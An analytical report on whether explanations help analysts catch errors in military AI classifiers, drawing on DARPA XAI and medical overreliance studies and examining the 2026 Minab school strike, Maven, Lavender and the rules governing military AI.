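Oregon State University ran some of the programme's most careful comparisons, but it used agents that play strategy games. These agents choose a sequence of actions, whereas a classifier labels an existing item. The studies are therefore better evidence about how people learn from explanations than about which explanation suits an analyst.

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a series of studies. In the first, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions about which part of a map to attack, and they predicted each decision before the agent made it. One group received no explanations, one saw heat maps of the agent's attention, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, and one saw both.

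At the end, participants wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better at this than the group with none. The bars helped participants predict the next move more than the heat maps did, but results in every group varied greatly across the 14 decisions, so an average would have hidden how unreliable the benefit was. Nobody seemed to improve with practice.

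The team suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its world. The team then built another agent that planned by predicting the consequences of its moves and could show those predictions. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the predictions made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the other 11 made 20. The group was small, and more statements don't necessarily mean better decisions.

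Changing how people used the explanations produced the clearest gain. Dodge and colleagues adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. At selected points, participants wrote what they thought should happen, watched the game, and then described what had happened, why, and what they would change. In the final study, everyone saw the same explanations, but only some followed this procedure. Those who did found more of the agent's reasoning flaws than the others did, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

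The researchers did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from predicting first. The procedure also takes time, so it would suit evaluating a new classifier better than working through a queue of a thousand alerts.

### What DARPA concluded in 2021

When the programme ended in 2021, its managers and lead evaluator published their own assessment. About 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Some models became more accurate when researchers trained them to produce explanations, apparently because the explanations gave the models extra information to learn from. This weakened the programme's original assumption that explainability must reduce performance, although the managers did not expect accuracy to improve in every case.

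The managers acknowledged that the psychology team could not turn theories of explanation into a computational model, a goal they called "a bridge too far", so the team produced descriptive models instead. They also reported finding no type of explanation that suited every user, and said that good measures of an explanation's effectiveness still needed much more work.

DARPA also abandoned its plan to test all the teams on common problems, because exploring many different problems seemed more valuable. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably improved the experiments, but without common problems, nobody could rank the 11 systems after four years or tell an intelligence agency which to adopt.

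The managers were interested in a Berkeley finding that users trusted a system more when they could give it advice than when it could only give explanations. Higher trust is not in itself an improvement, as the invented table shows. But an analyst who can tell a classifier to ignore the loading bay can correct it, which a heat map alone doesn't let her do.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

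Medical studies offer better evidence about professionals, because doctors read images for a living and researchers can recruit hundreds of them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The clinicians also saw AI predictions, some from a deliberately biased model and some with heat maps of the X-ray.

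| AI prediction | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model could mark parts of the picture that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so a clinician who understood them had grounds to reject the prediction. The heat maps undid only 2.3 points of the damage, which could easily be due to chance. Most clinicians in the study did not spot that the model had learned the wrong thing, although this is the situation in which advocates of explanations say an analyst will.

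Broader reviews found similar results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with an explainable system than alone, but no better than people who received the system's predictions without explanations. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better alone and to raise it when the people were.

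That last finding supports using analysts to check a classifier with many false alarms, since a person who watches the clip is usually more accurate. For tasks in which the software is more accurate than people, keeping a human in the process may still be right for legal or moral reasons, but it won't necessarily reduce errors.

Explanations may fail to improve decisions because users treat them as arguments for the answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission test questions and on the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and helped no more than showing the AI's confidence did.

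Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on the effort of checking the AI's answer. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could check the answer without them. On this account, users accept an answer without checking it when the effort seems to outweigh the consequences of a mistake, not because they trust explanations blindly.

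This may explain much of the disagreement between studies. A doctor given a heat map over an X-ray still has to do most of the diagnosis, whereas an analyst shown the three seconds in which a soldier lifts a crate has little left to check. If so, the best explanation for an analyst is the one that exposes a wrong result fastest, even if it reveals little about the network. Tests on surveillance video would better establish whether the theory holds, since a pointer to the wrong three seconds could also make an analyst miss the right ones.

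### Other ways to improve decisions

Showing uncertainty is the simplest alternative. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict incomes from personal data with an AI's help. Seeing a confidence score led them to follow the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't. Explanations of single predictions had no clear effect of this kind. Their decisions still didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the AI didn't. An analyst who can watch the clip can make better use of a low confidence score, if the unit has calibrated the scores for the conditions in the clip.

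Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compares three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. Some decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some waited for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a unit that chose its software by a satisfaction survey might pick one that does less to prevent overreliance. The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

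Requiring professionals to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's may make them less willing to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task. As with explanations, whether it is worth including depends on how often the AI is right.

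An analyst can usefully make a first judgment when she is deciding what a selected clip shows. The display could hide the label "loading" until she has written down what the soldiers are doing, so she would know that something had raised an alert but not which label the classifier had given it. A first judgment makes little sense for sorting clips, because watching every clip before seeing its score would defeat the purpose of the classifier.

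Delays have a similar limit. Adding thirty seconds to each of 1,000 alerts would take more than eight hours, most of them spent on false alarms that she would have rejected anyway. The same delay before a target nomination would take very little time in comparison. But a delay helps only if people use it to look at the evidence, and an officer who has already made up his mind may just wait for the button to become active.

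### How far the results apply to analysts

About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants in DARPA's studies (85%) took part unsupervised, many of them through online services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They earned small sums for unfamiliar tasks and faced no serious consequences if they were wrong. Trained analysts should be better at catching a classifier's mistakes, because they know what a loading operation looks like, can consult other sources and have a professional reputation to protect.

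Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so they still followed a wrong suggestion, or made some other mistake, more than half the time.

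Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure made some forms of AI assistance more useful relative to others. People who tended to rely on the AI too much also used each form differently from those who didn't. The design that works best in an unhurried experiment may therefore not work best in an operations centre, and one design may not suit every analyst.

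The largest difference between the experiments and analysts' work is probably how often the AI is right. In most experiments it is right well over half the time, so participants learn that agreeing with it is usually correct. An analyst whose queue is 92% false alarms learns to expect errors, and she may dismiss the one real loading event among a dozen clips of parked trucks. An explanation that makes people more inclined to agree might help her. A commander who sees only alerts that others have already approved is more at risk of accepting a false one.

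A unit can get more relevant evidence from its own work. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An intelligence unit could similarly add old clips with known answers to the ordinary queue, some with correct alerts and some with false ones. It would vary at random which explanation accompanies each clip. The analysts would know about the tests, but not which clips were part of them. After a few months, the unit would have separate figures for how its own analysts, working at their normal pace, handled correct and false alerts with each explanation. It would have to remove the test clips before anyone put them in a report.

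## Investigating strikes in which machine classification may have played a part

After a strike kills civilians, five narrow questions are more useful to an inquiry than the common question of whether AI was to blame, which is too broad to answer. A strike can go wrong even when every classifier gave a correct result, and a classifier's mistake does no harm if somebody catches it in time.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Likely remedy |
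|---|---|---|
| Was the label wrong from the start? | The original image or report, and who or what labelled it | A better classifier, or better training for analysts |
| Was the label once right but out of date? | The date of the label and every later image of the site | A rule on how often someone must check it again |
| Did a warning fail to reach the people who decided? | Notes in other databases, and a list of who could open them | Links between the databases |
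| Did people skip a check or ignore a warning? | Logs, orders and interviews | Changes to procedures, staffing and deadlines |
| What did the machine add? | The model's inputs and outputs, its version, and the time people spent on each result | A better model or display, or limits on its use |

Several failures may all have been necessary for the strike. An old label might have been harmless if a warning had arrived, and the missing warning might have been harmless if someone had looked at a recent photograph. In that case, fixing any one of these failures would have prevented the deaths, so which one a person calls "the cause" depends as much on what they want to fix as on what happened.

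### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the spring. The Pentagon had not published the full inquiry by late October.

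The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, workers fenced the school off from the base, took down the watchtowers and added three entrances for the public. They also marked out a sports pitch in the yard and painted the walls blue and pink. Satellite images date the wall to 2015 and show a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, which were lawful targets. A label that was correct for the block as a whole could therefore be wrong for the school.

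The building's label was probably accurate at first and later went out of date. But in March, people familiar with the strike gave the Post different accounts of what the label was. One said that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, and could not say whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. If the label was "factory", it may never have been right. Confirming this would require the building's record, which is secret.

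The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by American newspapers, gives the age of the imagery as seven years. But an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. A newer photograph might therefore not have been enough, because somebody also had to notice what had changed and connect it with the label.

In 2019 one analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites an unnamed US official with knowledge of the inquiry, who said that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies. The people who developed the targets did not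 know about it.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Every site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current, but a person familiar with the process told the Post only that the agency for this site was "probably" either the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the war, or the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

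The Pentagon keeps separate "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites, which might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told Associated Press that staff there knew the lists were out of date. He said the office was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its size and the work stopped. It isn't public whether updated lists would have included this school, although the school had been online for years and, as Reuters found, appeared in Iranian business listings.

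### Warnings that did arrive

The specific warning in the 2019 note never reached the people who needed it, though a more general one apparently did. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

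In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives more detail from CNN's earlier reporting (袁, 2026). It reports that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the entries for the most urgent targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces. Many lower-priority entries remained unrevised when the strikes began, and some relied on ten-year-old information. Both the old database and its replacement indicated that users had to update the Iranian entries before using them.

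This order of work was reasonable in one respect, because a launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But the building would still have been there the next day, which was a reason not to strike it until someone had checked it. Surprise matters most on the first day of a war when the targets are air defences and missiles, as commanders might point out, but it is harder to see why it would matter for an old building at the edge of a base.

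A warning that appears on a large share of entries is also easy to ignore, because commanders learn from it that some entries are probably wrong, but not which ones. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, so staff would have seen them during ordinary work. An inquiry should establish how many entries carried the warning, how many of those the military struck and who had the authority to override it. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether commanders made one exception or had stopped heeding the warning.

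It is unclear which formal checks took place. US practice includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older Iranian targets might not have received updated vetting because the operation was so fast and large.

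Some checks could have taken place without revealing an error. Military lawyers review each target, but as Just Security points out, a lawyer who works from the old classification cannot see that it is wrong. Five people who all read the same database entry are still relying on one source. Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that he could hardly find people for it as early as 2017.

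The inquiry has lacked one of its usual sources, the detailed review of satellite images and other intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out after a notable strike. This review is the third stage of what the military calls battle damage assessment. The first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third by early July, but a US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigator delivered findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years.

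### How many people died

The published figures differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Post reported in March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported in July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian state media, as Associated Press reported in the summer | 168 in total |
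| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm | 157 to 168, of whom it has named 157: 123 children and 34 adults |
| A UN mission, as EconoTimes reported in October | 157 |

The number 168 appears in the table both as the total and as the number of children. The Airwars count is the most reliable, because its researchers spent months matching deaths to names. All the children they identified were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

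Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Just Security describes three impacts, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils after the first. A later account describes two missiles, and the Associated Press could not verify how many there were. The number and timing matter to the inquiry because missiles launched together would have left no time to reconsider, but if there was a gap between launches, someone might have looked at the first impact and stopped the rest.

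### The dispute over AI's role

In the first weeks, most officials who spoke to journalists doubted that AI had caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the many people who study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a war. They said the base in Minab would already have been on such a list, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

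In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026), Crootof compared the Minab strike with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The United States also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. That was 18 years before Project Maven, so this kind of mistake doesn't require AI.

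Bloomberg's account in September, which drew on officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, was less favourable to the software. According to Erfan's summary of it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, although Erfan's headline blames only AI. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

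Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but this doesn't settle what AI contributed, because a person who makes the final decision can still rely on the machine by approving its recommendation without checking the basis for it.

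The accounts from March and September are easier to reconcile if "AI" is divided into the different things that it could have done:

- **Labelling the image.** A computer-vision model might have looked at a picture of the school and classified it as military. No public account provides evidence of this, and officials told reporters in March that an AI system was unlikely to be the origin of the error.
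- **Passing on the old label.** Maven might have taken the entry from the database, added coordinates and ranked it among the other targets. This would fit both the March reports that the label was old and Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. The Post reported that Maven did suggest, locate and rank targets in this campaign.
- **Summarising documents.** A language model might have described the site without mentioning the date of its sources. That is possible but there is no public evidence for it.
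- **Raising the pace.** The software might have produced so many targets that people had little time for each, whether or not it handled this one.

Just Security warned in the spring about the second of these possibilities, in which Maven would not have created the error but might have "laundered" it by presenting an old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Once software has put an entry from 2013 on a current map with precise coordinates and a rank, it looks much like any other entry, and its age is harder to see than it would be in a yellowing paper file.

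The evidence for faster work is stronger, although it doesn't concern the school directly. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. She thought this was eroding the ability to verify targets. According to The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If a proper check of one site takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would occupy about 63 analysts for an eight-hour shift, and checking 5,000 would occupy more than 310.

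The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven helped match weapons to targets. This help also saved time. Staff could have used the time saved to check each choice for longer, but commanders seem to have used much of it to hit more targets.

Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Semafor's on what the investigators concluded, because it came later and its sources took part in the inquiry. But the claim of "overreliance" needs to be backed by measurements, such as how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, how often they opened a recent image, and whether they treated targets from other sources with more care. If they reviewed lists compiled by people just as quickly, the problem was haste rather than trust in a machine.

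It is also hard to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The school's entry was already in the database, and planners using paper maps could have chosen it. But a slower staff might not have got to a low-priority building on the first morning.

### Which explanation would have exposed the error

Much of the research on explaining classifiers would not have helped in Minab, even if a vision model had examined the site and the officer responsible had seen every type of explanation. That research explains how a model got from its input to its output, and in Minab the input was wrong.

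| Explanation | What it would probably have shown | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The roof and walls of a building | No, because the building was really there |
| Calibrated score | A high probability that the object was a building | No, because it would not cover the building's use |
| Written summary | A building that belonged to a naval base | No, if the model had only the old entry to work from |
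| Comparison of old and new images | A wall, new entrances and a play area | Probably, if someone asked what the changes meant |
| Dated source record | An old label, and a later note that contradicted it | Probably, if the note was linked and someone had to respond |

A heat map could have accurately shown what the classifier relied on. On an image from 2013, it might have marked the watchtowers, which were there at the time and were a good reason to call the place military. The officer would then have seen sensible evidence for a conclusion that had since become false. If Maven merely copied the label from a database, there was no image classification for a heat map to explain.

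A dated record would have directed attention to the weak point. Using the details that have since become public, it might have read:

> The building is categorized as a naval facility. This label predates the wall between the building and the base. The newest image used is about seven years old. In 2019 an analyst identified the building as a school, and nobody has resolved the conflict.

The record has to show the date of the evidence separately from the date of the last review. Staff reportedly reviewed this building several times, so a display with only a "last reviewed" field could have made the entry look recent. The record also has to include notes from other systems. Without the 2019 note, even an entry with correct dates would have shown the officer only that the label was old, which the existing warnings already did.

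Those warnings are the main reason to doubt that a better record would have been enough. Commanders who overrode a general alert might also have overridden a specific one, though "this may be a school" would have been harder to leave unanswered than "this entry is old". The software could also hold such a target until a named person had looked at a current image and recorded a reason for going ahead. For a building, the delay would usually do little harm.

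### The vehicle at Barisha

Machine classification may have repeated an old mistake in Minab, but in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, it reportedly made a correct detection that helped lead to the deaths of two men. One night in 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most of the aircraft and sensors overhead were watching it. About 300 metres away, three farm workers, including the two men who were killed, were driving home from an olive press.

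*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three of them had bought coffee on the way and were having fun.

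The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so the journalists who first examined the case could not have asked about it.

The label "vehicle" was correct and up to date, but it is still unknown why the commander judged the vehicle to be a threat. A vehicle detector responds in the same way to vehicles used by fighters and by farm workers, so its alert was no evidence that the men were fighters. Any such evidence had to come from something else, such as the vehicle's route, its speed or its distance from the compound. An inquiry would need to find out which of these the commander considered and how long he had to do so. It should also ask whether the alert made the vehicle seem suspicious, since people can easily mistake an object for a target when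 a targeting system has picked it out.

Maven may have mattered more here than in Minab, because the vehicle wouldn't have been attacked if nobody had noticed it. But the helicopter crews might have seen it a minute later without Maven, and the public account doesn't include the timings that would show this, or what the crews could see. A heat map over the vehicle would again have been accurate but useless, because the missing information was who was inside. If nobody could find that out in time, the display should have shown that the occupants were unidentified.

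### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia in an investigation published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. Engineers trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country before the system arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Shabibi concluded that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the system reduced it.

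The second conclusion is easier to defend than any claim that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven's algorithms. A researcher can therefore compare only the whole campaign before December 2017 with the whole campaign afterwards, and much else changed around that time.

The largest change was in the rules. President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017, and US strikes surged in April of that year, according to Amnesty International findings reported in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Maven arrived eight months later. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven was not at the base until near the end of that first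 year.

More strikes generally mean more deaths, even if each strike is no more dangerous than before:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If 20 strikes killed 10 civilians in one period and 60 strikes killed 30 in the next, deaths tripled but the rate stayed at 0.5 per strike. Comparing totals would make the new software look harmful, although the rise came entirely from the larger number of strikes. Comparing deaths per strike removes this problem but doesn't account for looser rules, which may let commanders attack in places where they would previously have held back.

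The date Maven arrived also does not reliably show when people used it, because special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. If few strikes in the first months depended on Maven, the "after" period includes many in which it played no part. This would hide any harm the system caused, as well as any benefit.

The number of civilian deaths is itself disputed. In its statement on Amnesty's findings, US Africa Command said that it had carried out 110 airstrikes since June 2017 and killed more than 800 "terrorists" without killing or injuring any civilians. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths since 2007, at least 35 times the command's total of two. A change in how well either side records deaths could easily alter its count by more than any effect of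 the software.

A better study would compare the change in Somalia with the change in a similar campaign that had the same new rules but not Maven:

estimated effect = change in deaths per strike with Maven − change in deaths per strike without it

If the rate rose by 0.3 in Somalia and by 0.2 in the other campaign, the remaining 0.1 might be due to Maven. Yemen might serve as the other campaign if Maven was not in use there, though the two wars differ in many other ways. The best evidence would be the military's log of which strikes began with an alert. Researchers could compare those strikes with strikes on similar targets that people had found by themselves.

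The investigation could still be right. Maven could have increased harm in Somalia, and a detector that was wrong more than half the time is a plausible cause. The same difficulties apply to anyone who argues that the software made strikes more precise. With public data, neither side can separate Maven's effect from that of the escalation already under way.

### Lavender's reported error rate

The best-known claim about errors in AI targeting concerns people rather than buildings or vehicles. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system named Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender used data on most of Gaza's residents to rate how likely each was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak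 it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

According to these sources, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Officers then often spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 13%, or from roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. This figure counts people on a list, not all of whom became targets of a strike, and it leaves out anyone else who was in a building that was struck.

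The 90% figure is also an average over the whole list. If the army lowered the threshold when it wanted more names, as some of the sources described, the added names would have had a higher error rate than the sample. The figure depends, too, on the definition used in the check. One source objected that the training data had included civil defence workers, and a check that used the same loose definition would have counted them as correct identifications.

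The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The system is a classifier if it uses a trained model to rate each person, but not if it only stores what analysts have entered. An outside inspector could establish which it does from the software and its logs. Neither is public, so the 10% figure remains a detailed allegation from anonymous officers.

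A 20-second check would be a serious weakness even if the error rate was lower than reported. In that time, a reviewer can establish a person's sex but can hardly tell whether a data trail that looks like a militant's belongs to a relative who uses the same phone.

### Whether machines could catch what people miss

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error in Minab. People missed gradual changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. Software can compare thousands of pairs of images without fatigue and search maps and business listings for every entry on a target list. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps, and people to review any mismatch. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

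This is a good use for a classifier because a false alarm costs so little. Suppose that a list contains 5,000 old sites, ten of which have become schools, clinics or homes. The software flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- sites correctly flagged: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- sites wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 4,990 ≈ 250
- time to check all 258 at half an hour each: 129 hours

Only 3% of the flags are right, which is far too few for choosing targets. But the flags are excellent for removing targets, since 16 analysts could find eight protected sites in a day. The software still misses two, and officers may assume that somebody has cleared any site without a flag. An opponent who knows about the check can also label a barracks as a school on a public map, which is one reason people have to review the mismatches.

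Maven's own models performed poorly in snow and unfamiliar terrain, which is a reason for caution about the image comparison. Searching a business directory is much easier and would have found the school in Minab.

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can have fewer accidents than human drivers even though each accident attracts more attention. He notes that the comparison is limited because faster targeting lets a force carry out more strikes, while a safer car doesn't normally lead people to drive five times as far. If software halves the share of strikes that are wrong while the number of strikes triples, there are 50% more wrong strikes. With five times as many strikes, the share would have to fall by four fifths to keep the number of wrong strikes the same.

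## Who checks these systems, and under what rules

Several people have a chance to catch an error like the one in Minab. Somebody approves the model, and somebody sets limits on what it can be used for. Analysts and officers review its results, users leave records, and investigators read those records if something goes wrong. Each check works only if the person responsible can see something that might make them refuse.

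| Check | Who is responsible in the US system | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a model | The agency that supplies it, and independent testers | Error rates for this version on footage like the unit's own |
| Limits on purpose | Officials who write policy, and commanders who adopt the tool | The approved uses, and what people actually do with the results |
| Review of each result | Analysts, target developers, military lawyers and the commander | The recording or image, its date, and any evidence against the label |
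| Records during use | The unit, the vendor and the owners of the databases | The data and model version behind each result, and who accepted it |
| Inquiry afterwards | An investigator from outside the command, then Congress | All of the above, and the people involved |

### What the written rules require

A handful of documents set most of the public standards. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the US intelligence agencies published their own principles and an ethics framework a few months later. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with autonomous functions. NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024.

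| Document | On explanation and traceability | On human judgment | Does it bind? | Does it cover analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles | Staff need an "appropriate understanding" of the technology; methods must be "transparent and auditable" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | As policy inside the department | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes, inside the department | No, only weapons |
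| Intelligence community principles and framework | Users should understand "how and why the AI generated its outputs" | "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment" | No, the framework is a guide and "not a checklist" | Yes |
| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | "clear human responsibility shall apply" | As a political commitment | Yes |
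| JSP 936 | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | "Human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established" | Yes, inside the ministry | Yes, but not at GCHQ, which is outside the ministry |

None of these documents defines "appropriate", though much depends on the word. One reason to leave it open is that a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, while an analyst can study a depot for a week. But an officer who glances at a target for 20 seconds can also call that an appropriate level of judgment, and nobody can use the text to prove otherwise.

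The Pentagon's two documents mention both the technology and its data sources, and the data sources were what mattered in Minab, but neither document sets a maximum age for the data. A system could give a faithful, well-documented explanation of a result based on a ten-year-old label and arguably satisfy all five.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It rescinds President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight.

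The new memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It doesn't mention explanation, traceability or human judgment, and it mentions human oversight of AI only when accusing America's competitors of neglecting it. Commanders remain accountable, but under a clause about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Civilians near a target abroad depend on a more general requirement that AI systems comply with applicable laws. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

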